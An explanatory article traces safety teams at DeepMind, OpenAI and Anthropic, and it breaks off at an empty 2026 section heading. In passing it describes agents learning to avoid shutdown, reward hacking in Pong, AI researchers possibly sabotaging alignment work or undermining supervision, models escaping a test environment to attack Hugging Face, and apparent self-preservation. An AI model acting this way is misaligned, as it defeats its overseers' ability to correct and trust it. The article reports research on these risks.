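# Safety teams inside frontier AI companies: how they formed, what became of them, and why researchers leave

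## How safety teams formed at DeepMind and OpenAI, and why Anthropic split off

The main job of a safety team at an AI company is to study or reduce the dangers of the AI that the company builds. The best-known teams work at frontier AI companies, or frontier labs, the few firms that build the most capable general AI models of their time. DeepMind, which started in London in 2010 and was bought by Google in 2014, had safety researchers by the mid-2010s. OpenAI opened in San Francisco in December 2015 as a nonprofit and hired safety researchers from its first year. In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which described itself as a safety and research company. Staff have moved among the three ever since, and many have resigned, some with public warnings about their employer.

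Most technical staff at these companies try to make models more capable, for example at writing code or finishing long tasks without help. Safety staff study what could go wrong with the same models. They test whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen, try to understand its internal workings (a field called interpretability), and build tools to monitor what it does in use. Much of their research is on alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Many of them took up the work because they were worried about systems that did not yet exist, above all artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

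In practice the two kinds of work overlap, sometimes within a single piece of research.

### A method that served both purposes

The clearest case is *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a joint OpenAI and DeepMind paper by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. Somebody has to write the rule that determines the reward. In a video game, the rule can use the score, but nobody knows how to write one for a robot that should scramble an egg, one of the paper's examples. A program trained on a rough approximation of the rule will often earn a high reward without scrambling the egg properly.

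The paper's answer was to learn the rule from people. The program starts by acting more or less at random, and the software records it. A person watches two clips, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one, calls a tie, or says that the two cannot be compared. A separate neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those choices. It gives a number to every moment of a clip, and the totals for two clips, R1 and R2, yield the probability that the person will prefer the first:

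P = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

If two clips have equal totals, each is predicted to have a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. A lead of one unit raises a clip's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two units raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices. Meanwhile, the program trains in the ordinary way, using the reward model's numbers as its score. As its behaviour changes, it produces new clips. People judge some of them, and their judgements are used to improve the reward model.

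The paper mattered because the method took so little human effort. People gave feedback on less than one per cent of the program's interactions with its surroundings, and a hired rater needed three to five seconds for a typical comparison. On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons brought the program close to the results of training on the true score. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The method matched or beat ordinary training on some, but on Qbert it never got past the first level. The researchers also showcased a simulated one-legged robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons made in under an hour. They saw no obvious way to write a reward for that behaviour.

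When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the human comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the program maximised that part. This is a simple case of the alignment problem, and their paper cites concern about misaligned systems as one motive for the work. The other motive was to greatly widen what reinforcement learning could do by finding a way to teach goals that nobody can write down.

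The method achieved both aims. A language model trained only on internet text continues whatever text it receives and has no particular tendency to answer questions. OpenAI's researchers moved the method from robots to language by having people compare written answers instead of clips. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues reported that raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), to those of the plain GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, released that November, used much the same method, and rival chatbots followed. In *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of the book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao counts learning from human feedback, code generation and scaling laws among several safety projects that later brought OpenAI commercial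 success. Scaling laws are the finding that a model's performance improves predictably with more data, parameters and compute (the computing power used to train and run it).

### DeepMind's group

Two of the 2017 paper's DeepMind authors, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, shaped the company's early safety research. Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, was worried about the dangers of AI before the company had developed much technology. In a 2011 interview on LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early discussion of AI risk, he ranked AI as the greatest danger of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

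The first papers broke that fear into smaller problems. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford University, dealt with the off switch. A robot that earns reward for sorting boxes earns less whenever somebody stops it, so trial and error may teach it to avoid the person with the button. Orseau and Armstrong worked out conditions under which interruptions do not distort what the program learns, so that in the long run it behaves as if nobody would interrupt it. One standard learning algorithm already met these conditions, and another needed a slight change. The result applied to simple learners in a mathematical setting and gave little indication of how a system able to reason about its own off switch would behave.

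*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike and colleagues, introduced eight tiny games, each isolating one way an agent can go wrong. In one, a box blocks the agent's way to a goal, and the agent can push it into a corner where it can't be retrieved. Only a second score, hidden from the agent, takes the box into account. Two of the better learning algorithms of the day unsurprisingly solved none of the games satisfactorily, since nothing in their training told them about the hidden score. The games were meant as a test that later methods could pass.

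A year later, Leike, Legg and others turned the human-preferences method into a research programme in *Scalable Agent Alignment via Reward Modeling* (2018). People can judge a backflip by looking, but not the design of a computer chip. For such tasks, the paper proposed using the same method to train helper systems on easier parts of the judging. These systems would assist the person evaluating the harder task, and the step would be repeated for still harder tasks. Nobody had shown that errors would not accumulate along the chain, but the idea has stayed near the centre of the field, and DeepMind's staff now pursue a version of it called amplified oversight.

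By 2022 the group was formally organized into teams, including an Alignment team, which studied how a system might knowingly act against its designers' wishes, and a Scalable Alignment team. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* describes the Scalable Alignment team's work as getting capable systems to do what people want, even when people find it hard to say what that is. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, and the combined company began building the Gemini models, which put the safety researchers inside one of the largest commercial AI efforts in the world.

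Their August 2024 update, *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, describes a team with two parts. AGI Alignment had the subteams for interpretability and oversight. Frontier Safety tested models for dangerous abilities and maintained the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on which abilities should trigger which precautions. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the team, with Legg as executive sponsor. Dragan also ran the wider safety organisation, which included the people who did safety training for the Gemini models of the time. The update reported growth of 39 per cent in 2023 and 37 per cent in the first part of 2024, which means the team nearly doubled from a small base in about a year and a half. Asked for a headcount, one of the post's writers put it between 30 and 50, depending on where one draws the boundaries. In the same post, the team conceded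 to critics that the Frontier Safety Framework contained no commitments, but argued that what counts is whether the testing gets done.

In April 2025 the team published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, its fullest statement of method. The paper sorts the dangers into misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes, and structural risks that arise among many parties with no single one at fault, and it focuses on the first two. It relies on security, restricted access and monitoring to counter misuse. For misalignment, it proposes training models well, with AI helping people to judge AI. In case that training fails, it also proposes treating the model as an untrusted insider whose actions other systems check.

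By July 2026 the team had shifted its emphasis towards Google's products. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, explain that it had long avoided Gemini's day-to-day priorities because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks. The team changed course because current models now look similar enough to the systems that may soon automate AI research. A new area, Deep Alignment, works directly with the Gemini teams on training. The interpretability group, under Neel Nanda, largely gave up sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a network's activity into readable parts, after mostly negative results in practical uses. It now works on problems such as detecting misuse in live products and finding out why models misbehave. In one case, apparent attempts at self-preservation resulted from ambiguous instructions. Frontier Safety work has spread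 well beyond the team to many parts of Google.

Shah leads the team in 2026. Neither that summary nor the recruitment notice that accompanied it, Farquhar and Shah's *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, gives a headcount, so the range from 2024 remains the best public figure, though it is probably out of date. The notice claims significant support from the leadership of DeepMind and Google, as would be expected in a job advertisement. Farquhar and Shah also admit that the team's attention to future systems has probably made it late to useful work on present ones, which is more persuasive because it is less flattering.

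That leadership changed within weeks, when Demis Hassabis, who had run DeepMind since he co-founded it, stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). At the end of the month, news broke that Google would move a team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. This seems to have been the AI responsibility team, which tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots. It was apparently separate from Shah's group, although the headline of DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) makes the move sound like the end of that group. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarises reporting by the Wall Street Journal,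 says that members feared losing contact with Gemini's developers and, with it, the ability to ask the right questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that would stay in DeepMind, but Google refused. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams together would strengthen their influence on its products. Even if Shah's researchers stayed where they were, Google relies on many teams to test for dangerous abilities, and one of the larger ones now reports to the people who manage the company's relations with governments.

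### OpenAI before the split

OpenAI's safety research developed around Dario Amodei, who arrived from Google Brain in 2016. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he had just co-written with Chris Olah, Paul Christiano and others, used an imaginary cleaning robot to set out practical questions, such as how to keep the robot from knocking over a vase when its instructions don't mention vases. Christiano also joined OpenAI and led the work on human feedback. Olah studied how neural networks work internally. Geoffrey Irving worked with Christiano on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges, on the theory that defending a lie is harder than telling one. Irving moved to DeepMind in 2019, and DeepMind's oversight researchers still work on debate.

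Amodei's team also built language models, work that by Hao's account in *Empire of AI* grew out of its safety research. Amodei told her in 2019 that he wanted a model good enough for people to talk to and correct, since a simulated robot cannot discuss human values. That was part of the case for GPT-2. For its successor, he wanted to use all ten thousand specialised chips in a supercomputer that Microsoft was building for OpenAI, at a time when a training run on a few dozen was considered large. Some colleagues argued for scaling up in smaller steps. Hao reports that Amodei wanted OpenAI to scale up as fast as possible and hold back the release, so that it would have a lead and could use the time to make the model safe.

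When OpenAI (2020) announced his departure, it credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and with setting its research direction jointly with Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The group about to leave over safety thus included some of the people most responsible for the models that made safety urgent.

### Who left, and what they founded

The notice, published on 29 December 2020, said that Dario Amodei and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues" were planning a new project. Readers on LessWrong compiled the colleagues' names in the thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Olah and the policy director, Jack Clark, announced their exits on Twitter, and other commenters added Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, had been vice president of safety and policy.

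Anthropic announced itself on 28 May 2021, along with a $124 million funding round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to research on AI risk. The other investors included James McClave, Dustin Moskovitz, the Center for Emerging Risk Research and Eric Schmidt (Anthropic, 2021). Several of the investors came from, or gave to, the circles around effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate where money and effort do the most good, and that had come to rank AI among the gravest threats to humanity. Anthropic raised the $124 million before it had a product. By comparison, *Gods and Demons* cites estimates that funding for AI safety research backed by the movement passed $100 million a year only in 2021 and 2022.

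Anthropic's founders registered it as a public benefit corporation. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests against a public purpose written into its charter, which for Anthropic is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. This protects directors who turn down profit for that purpose, but it compels them to do little, because only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance.

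Sources disagree on the number of founders because they count different groups. The usual figure is seven, as in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*: the two Amodeis, Olah, Clark, Brown, McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, a physicist who had led OpenAI's research on scaling laws. Some accounts add Mann, for a total of eight. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) counted the early staff who had come from OpenAI, the Amodeis and at least nine others. The ten people named above and Kaplan also make eleven. The newsletter Projects of AI gives fourteen, counting everyone who followed Amodei out in the weeks after he left. Neither the seven founders nor the eleven employees is a count of everyone OpenAI lost.

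### The reasons they gave, and when they gave them

Little of the evidence about motive dates from the time itself. In its notice, OpenAI said the departing employees had told the company that their project would probably focus "less on product development and more on research". OpenAI had launched its first commercial product that same year, a paid service that gave outside programmers access to its models, so there is a faint sign of disagreement over commerce in the record from the start. OpenAI also quoted Amodei telling colleagues that they all shared the goal of safe AGI. People are unlikely to air grievances in a farewell message published by their employer, so the message's politeness isn't evidence for or against a dispute.

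In its first announcement, Anthropic promised research into making large models more reliable, easier to interpret and more responsive to human feedback. It also promised to build and deploy what Amodei called "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems". The announcement did not criticise OpenAI. Those who left OpenAI had not turned against building powerful models, and their hope of staying away from products was already weaker in May than it had been in December.

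The story that Anthropic's founders left because OpenAI did not take safety seriously enough mostly emerged later. In an account reported by NDTV, Amodei attributed the split to differences of vision, and also described his belief in how much scaling improves AI. Hao's *Gods and Demons* gives a harsher account, in which Amodei and the other founders disagreed with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, over how seriously to take the possibility that AI could devastate civilisation. They also distrusted him. They thought he had been less than open about the terms of the Microsoft deal, and that he told people what they wanted to hear and let them find out the truth too late. Because they expected OpenAI to build something that might end civilisation, his honesty was a safety question for them.

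Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, who has also written a biography of Altman, found evidence for the safety explanation, but also for disputes over control and credit. According to The Decoder's summary of her report, *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach*, Amodei and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, quarrelled early on over whether the company might one day sell AGI to governments, including the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. Brockman could imagine it, but Amodei found it unacceptable. They later fought over control of the language models, and Amodei tried to keep Brockman away from the work. Amodei also felt passed over for credit and resented being left out of a meeting with Barack Obama.

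Hagey relied on interviews with current and former employees of both companies, according to eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*. By the time those employees spoke, the two firms were competing for customers and staff, and Anthropic's reputation rested partly on having been the more careful of the two, which is a reason to be skeptical of the neater accounts from either side. Hao and Hagey agree that the people who left doubted both OpenAI's caution and its leaders, so that much is fairly likely. The accounts of slights and a struggle for control rest on memory alone, but they largely fit with those doubts, since a researcher who thinks a colleague is reckless has good reason to keep him off the project.

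Christiano left OpenAI separately in January 2021 and did not join Anthropic. One commenter on *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* wondered what alignment research OpenAI had left without Christiano, Olah and the Amodeis, and whether that research would affect the company's pursuit of AGI. Another replied that Jan Leike had recently arrived from DeepMind and would lead the alignment team.

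## OpenAI's Superalignment team, from launch to dissolution

On 5 July 2023, Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, announced a major expansion of the company's alignment research. In OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), they wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade, that it could lead to human extinction, and that OpenAI had no way of controlling it. They would lead a new team to solve the problem in four years. Most of the old alignment team joined, along with researchers from elsewhere in the company, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

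### The plan

Learning from human feedback works only when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a system smarter than any programmer wrote a million lines of code, nobody could say with confidence whether it was safe to run, and a model trained on people's guesses might learn to produce whatever people approve of. Sutskever and Leike concluded that existing methods would not carry over to superintelligence.

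The team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of compute, and have it work out how to align systems smarter than itself. People would then have the smaller job of making sure they could trust that first automated researcher. To train it, the team would use AI systems to help people judge other AI systems, as Leike had proposed at DeepMind in 2018. The team would also study how models generalise from tasks people can judge to tasks people can't, and automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside the model. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

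The plan's obvious weakness is that a system able to do alignment research could also deliberately do it badly without people noticing. Sutskever and Leike partly conceded this in a footnote, where they listed models' inability to detect and undermine their supervision among the assumptions that could fail. Another footnote set a demanding standard for success, which was to convince other machine learning and safety researchers that the team had solved the problem. The team had until July 2027 to do this.

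### What the compute pledge promised

OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" tied the promise to what the company had secured by July 2023, however much it acquired later. If that was 100 units of computing a year, the wording leaves open whether OpenAI owed 20 units every year or 20 units in total.

| Year starting in July | OpenAI's compute | Share at 20 units every year | Share at 20 units over four years |
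|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2025 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 2026 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

The doubling is only an illustration, but any growth in OpenAI's total compute would shrink the pledged share. Many readers probably missed this. The South China Morning Post left out "to date" when it described the pledge, and Leike himself wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount". OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute, so it could arguably count compute used by other teams toward the pledge.

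Even so, the promise was unusually specific, since companies rarely put a number on their safety spending. The team's members could hold OpenAI to that number.

### A weak model teaches a strong one

The team published its best-known result five months later. Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a superintelligence, so *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) used a small AI model in place of the people and a large one in place of the superintelligence.

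They began by training a small model on a task with correct answers, which made it a competent but error-prone supervisor. The supervisor then labelled a fresh set of examples, mistakes included, and the researchers trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers, to find the best it could do. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

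share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor gets 60 per cent of answers right, the large model trained on correct answers gets 90, and the student gets 75, the student has recovered half the gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would get 60 per cent and recover none of it.

A large model may do more than copy its supervisor. It has already learned a great deal from its initial training on text, so the supervisor may only need to indicate which task to do. For example, a model that can write complicated code may well be able to detect whether the code does what the user asked.

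Burns and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. On 22 sets of language questions, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, students nearly always beat their supervisors. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, plain training recovered about 25 per cent of the gap. When the researchers also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where these contradicted the supervisor, the figure rose to nearly 80 per cent. With this change, GPT-4 trained by a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5.

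Results on chess puzzles were more mixed. Students recovered over 40 per cent of the gap when the two models were close in size, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. Training in steps, with a small model training a medium one that then trained a large one, improved the chess results, but it helped only slightly with the language questions and not at all with the remaining task. This method resembles the team's wider plan to use each generation of AI to help align the next.

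That task was to predict which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is what the reward model does in learning from human feedback. Students usually recovered only about 10 per cent of the gap, and almost never more than 20. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the ratings, added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. The result matters more than the others because OpenAI was using learning from human feedback to align its products. If weak supervision works worst on this task, human feedback alone probably won't be enough for much smarter systems, as Burns and colleagues concluded.

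The researchers also described two ways the experiment differs from the real problem. Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which is encouraging, but they hadn't been trained to predict small models' output. A superintelligence trained on human writing would be very good at predicting what people say, so it might easily imitate human errors. GPT-4 had also been trained on plenty of text by people who could do the tasks, whereas nobody has written down superhuman knowledge for a model to train on. Both differences probably make the results look too good. None of the methods worked in every setting, and the paper presents them as proofs of concept.

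Later theoretical work gives some support to the central finding. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student outperforms its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It also finds that the main limits are the quality of the weak teacher and the training objective. Better training can therefore make up for only some of a poor teacher's errors, which is a reason to pursue the other half of the team's plan and give human judges AI assistance.

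### The board crisis and the end of the team

Sutskever had already stopped working at OpenAI when the paper appeared in December. In November 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company had fired Sam Altman. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, later testified that the reasons included concerns about his honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight, according to Fortune (2026). Sutskever, also a board member, had voted for the firing and written a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". When the staff rebelled, he signed a letter calling for Altman's return. He testified that he did this to keep the company from being destroyed.

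Altman came back within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat. According to some reports, Sutskever led Superalignment remotely over the following months, but people familiar with the team denied this in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), saying he had no access to its work after November. Leike was left to run the team alone, soon after its other leader had tried to remove the chief executive.

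Sutskever formally left in mid-May 2024, and Leike resigned the same week. On 17 May Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He added that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute. Ten and a half months into Superalignment's planned four years, OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was dissolving the team and moving them to other parts of the company.

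Leike joined Anthropic later that month to continue much the same research. In June Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that intends to build superintelligence without selling other products first. Both men worried about superintelligence but still chose to work at companies trying to build it.

### Whether OpenAI delivered the compute

Four days after Leike's posts, Kahn reported in Fortune that OpenAI had never given the team anything close to the promised 20 per cent. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that it received far less through the ordinary quarterly budget, and that executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. One source said the team had to give up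 its more ambitious ideas as a result.

Kahn's sources were all anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back from people who criticised it. Five said the team's difficulty getting compute grew worse after the board crisis, which would fit with the loss of Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for the team's share. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

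OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. Altman and Greg Brockman had already replied to Leike on X, thanking him and promising to keep raising the standard of safety work, but in Kahn's account they did not address the team's compute. No one has published how much compute the team actually received.

The team very likely got much less compute than its members had expected. Six people told Kahn so, Leike publicly complained of a shortage, and OpenAI offered no figures in reply. Whether the company broke its promise depends on how one reads it. One source said the team never learned whether to expect 20 per cent a year, 5 per cent a year, or most of the total in the final year. At an even 5 per cent a year, OpenAI would have owed only a little over 4 per cent of its July 2023 compute by the time it dissolved the team. But a company that means to honour a vague promise would presumably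 explain how it is counting. OpenAI apparently never did, even to the team, and it turned down requests that would have brought the total closer to 20 per cent.

Several people with knowledge of OpenAI's safety work testified in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and Altman. KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury sided with OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on products, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. She placed the end of Superalignment in late 2024, about half a year too late, so her account is less reliable on dates than on the mood at the company. Published reports of what she and the other safety witnesses said about the team cover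 its closure but give no figure for its compute, so Kahn's article is still the main evidence on that point.

### What came after

On 28 May 2024, eleven days after Leike's posts, OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee that included Altman. He left it that September, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous abilities in its models, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders accept or reject them. The committee oversees the leaders' decisions and does no research.

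The committee belongs to the nonprofit and, since OpenAI restructured its business in 2025, has been able to demand further precautions and even halt a release. Superalignment never had comparable power over a launch. Kolter testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay, according to Lopatto and Field's trial coverage for The Verge. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, acknowledged "some limited evidence" that the nonprofit was trying to do its job as overseer.

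AGI Readiness, a smaller and shorter-lived team led by Miles Brundage, studied how well prepared OpenAI and the rest of the world were for AGI. It ended in October 2024, when Brundage resigned. Its economic research went to the company's new chief economist, but Brundage did not say where the other staff would go (Fortune, 2024).

Mission Alignment, created in September 2024 under Joshua Achiam, had seven members when OpenAI broke it up in early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its purpose as promoting the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of work to keep AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", but another version of the article's opening, quoted by Ftrain, describes the team as communicating the mission to the public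 and to employees. If the second description is more accurate, the team's end is little evidence about alignment research, despite its name. Critics have a weak case for listing it beside Superalignment as a lost safety team.

OpenAI still employs many more people on safety than Superalignment ever had. Kolter put the number at about 200 in May 2026, according to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*. His count included people who build guardrails, test models, investigate misuse and write rules for model behavior, as well as an alignment team that helps train the models. He also said other teams had taken on some of the research from Superalignment and AGI Readiness. He did not say how much, and the total does not show how many people work on systems smarter than their supervisors.

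OpenAI reorganised its safety teams again in July, putting them under Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems since 2024, then left. Zeff, who broke the story in WIRED, wrote that Saachi Jain would temporarily replace Heidecke and report to Glaese. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

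In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. That was weeks after some of the company's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain. The newspaper had described much the same arrangement, with senior staff in existing teams taking on separate risks, so the dispute is largely about whether this arrangement counts as a team.

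### The case for spreading safety staff across projects

OpenAI's leaders have defended this approach since the week Superalignment ended. In their reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman called for "a very tight feedback loop" between safety work and the models under development, and put more weight on testing those models than on theories about future ones. In July 2026, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, and that this made safety work harder to coordinate. He told WIRED that integrating safety work with model development would give it "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

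The history of Superalignment supports part of that argument. As a separate team, it had to ask executives for chips every quarter, and it had little leverage after Sutskever left. Safety researchers who help train the next flagship model work on something the company already wants to pay for, and they can catch problems before the model is finished. Rohin Shah's team at DeepMind moved its work closer to Gemini for similar reasons, though it had not first lost a dispute over compute.

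OpenAI created Superalignment because its leaders expected the methods used on current models to fail on much smarter ones, and the team's own experiment gave some evidence that they were right. Staff who must get a model ready for release in a few weeks will tend to put off a problem that may be years away. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports that OpenAI declined to comment on its current approach to aligning AGI when asked during the trial, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the long-term work survives. Jain also reports to an executive who is responsible for research, and who may have to choose between a safety objection and the schedule of a model that her own staff built.

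OpenAI has since added a check from outside that chain. In November 2026, it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. They can examine OpenAI's current systems, but their role is not to take over the research that Sutskever and Leike had planned to finish by July 2027.

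## Who has left since 2024, and what they said

Sutskever and Leike were the most senior safety researchers to leave OpenAI in 2024, but many others left that year, and a second group left OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. Press accounts often list them all together, which can mislead. People who resign in protest give up a well-paid job to make an accusation, while people who move to a rival may just prefer the new job. Dismissals are even harder to interpret, because the company and the employee both have a reputation to protect.

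### Kokotajlo's count

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance at OpenAI from 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He had thought about leaving before the board fired Altman, and decided to go because three directors who cared about AGI safety lost their seats in the aftermath. In an interview that August with Goldman (2024), published as *Exodus at OpenAI*, he estimated that only about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at the company were left.

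This is one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left, and he decided who counted. The known departures fit it fairly well, though. Goldman lists eight people who had left, including Collin Burns, first author of the weak-to-strong experiment. Adding Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo himself, two researchers whom OpenAI fired that spring, and William Saunders, who left earlier that year (Fortune, 2024), makes 14, which exactly matches the drop from 30 to 16. Goldman's article doesn't give Kokotajlo's full list, so the match could be a coincidence.

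Kokotajlo described "people sort of individually giving up". He couldn't speak for all of them but suspected they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also complained that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over which research on AGI's risks could be published. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company was proud of its safety record and considered "rigorous debate" crucial, but gave no staff numbers. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some of his friends still worked on AGI safety at OpenAI.

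### The agreements that kept people quiet

Kokotajlo could speak freely because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit papers. Many employees earned more in profit participation units, which work roughly like shares, than in salary. When they joined, they agreed to sign a "general release" within 60 days of leaving or lose their units, including those they had already earned. Most people saw the release only when they were leaving. Signing it meant promising never to criticise the company and never to reveal that promise. Kokotajlo said the units he was prepared to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

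OpenAI also had power over former staff because they could sell their units only in sales that the company organised. Anyone it excluded would be unable to sell.

The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed OpenAI's exit terms in Vox on 17 May 2024, the same day as Leike's posts about "shiny products". Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. Within a week, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise not to criticise the company, except where the promise was mutual. Because of these terms, the silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is weak evidence of what they thought.

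On 4 June, 13 people published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* They wanted protection from retaliation because, as the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported, they saw no effective government oversight of the companies. They asked the companies to:

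- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks
- set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body
- tolerate open criticism
- spare people who go public after other routes have failed

All the current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names. Platformer complained that the signers gave few details of the recklessness they alleged. That is fair, though less than two weeks had passed since OpenAI freed its former staff to criticise it, and they still had a duty to keep its secrets.

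Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. Relying on private information, Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in *Habryka’s Shortform Feed* that the company had offered at least one employee significant money to promise never to criticise it or mention the promise. In early July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms into severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States. He said it had never tied them to vested equity, had been removing them since 1 June, and would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

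McCandlish also wrote that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether signers could mention them. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden this, and Anthropic then said it was not denying that it had offered confidential agreements. Another former employee, who left in June 2023, had never been offered one. One commenter noted that such terms are common in severance templates, and that people who refuse them typically lose a few weeks' or months' extra pay, while OpenAI employees stood to lose all the equity they had earned. That seems right about the money, but Anthropic's secrecy was just as bad for public debate, and the company began removing the terms only after OpenAI's had caused a scandal.

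### Resignations in protest, 2026

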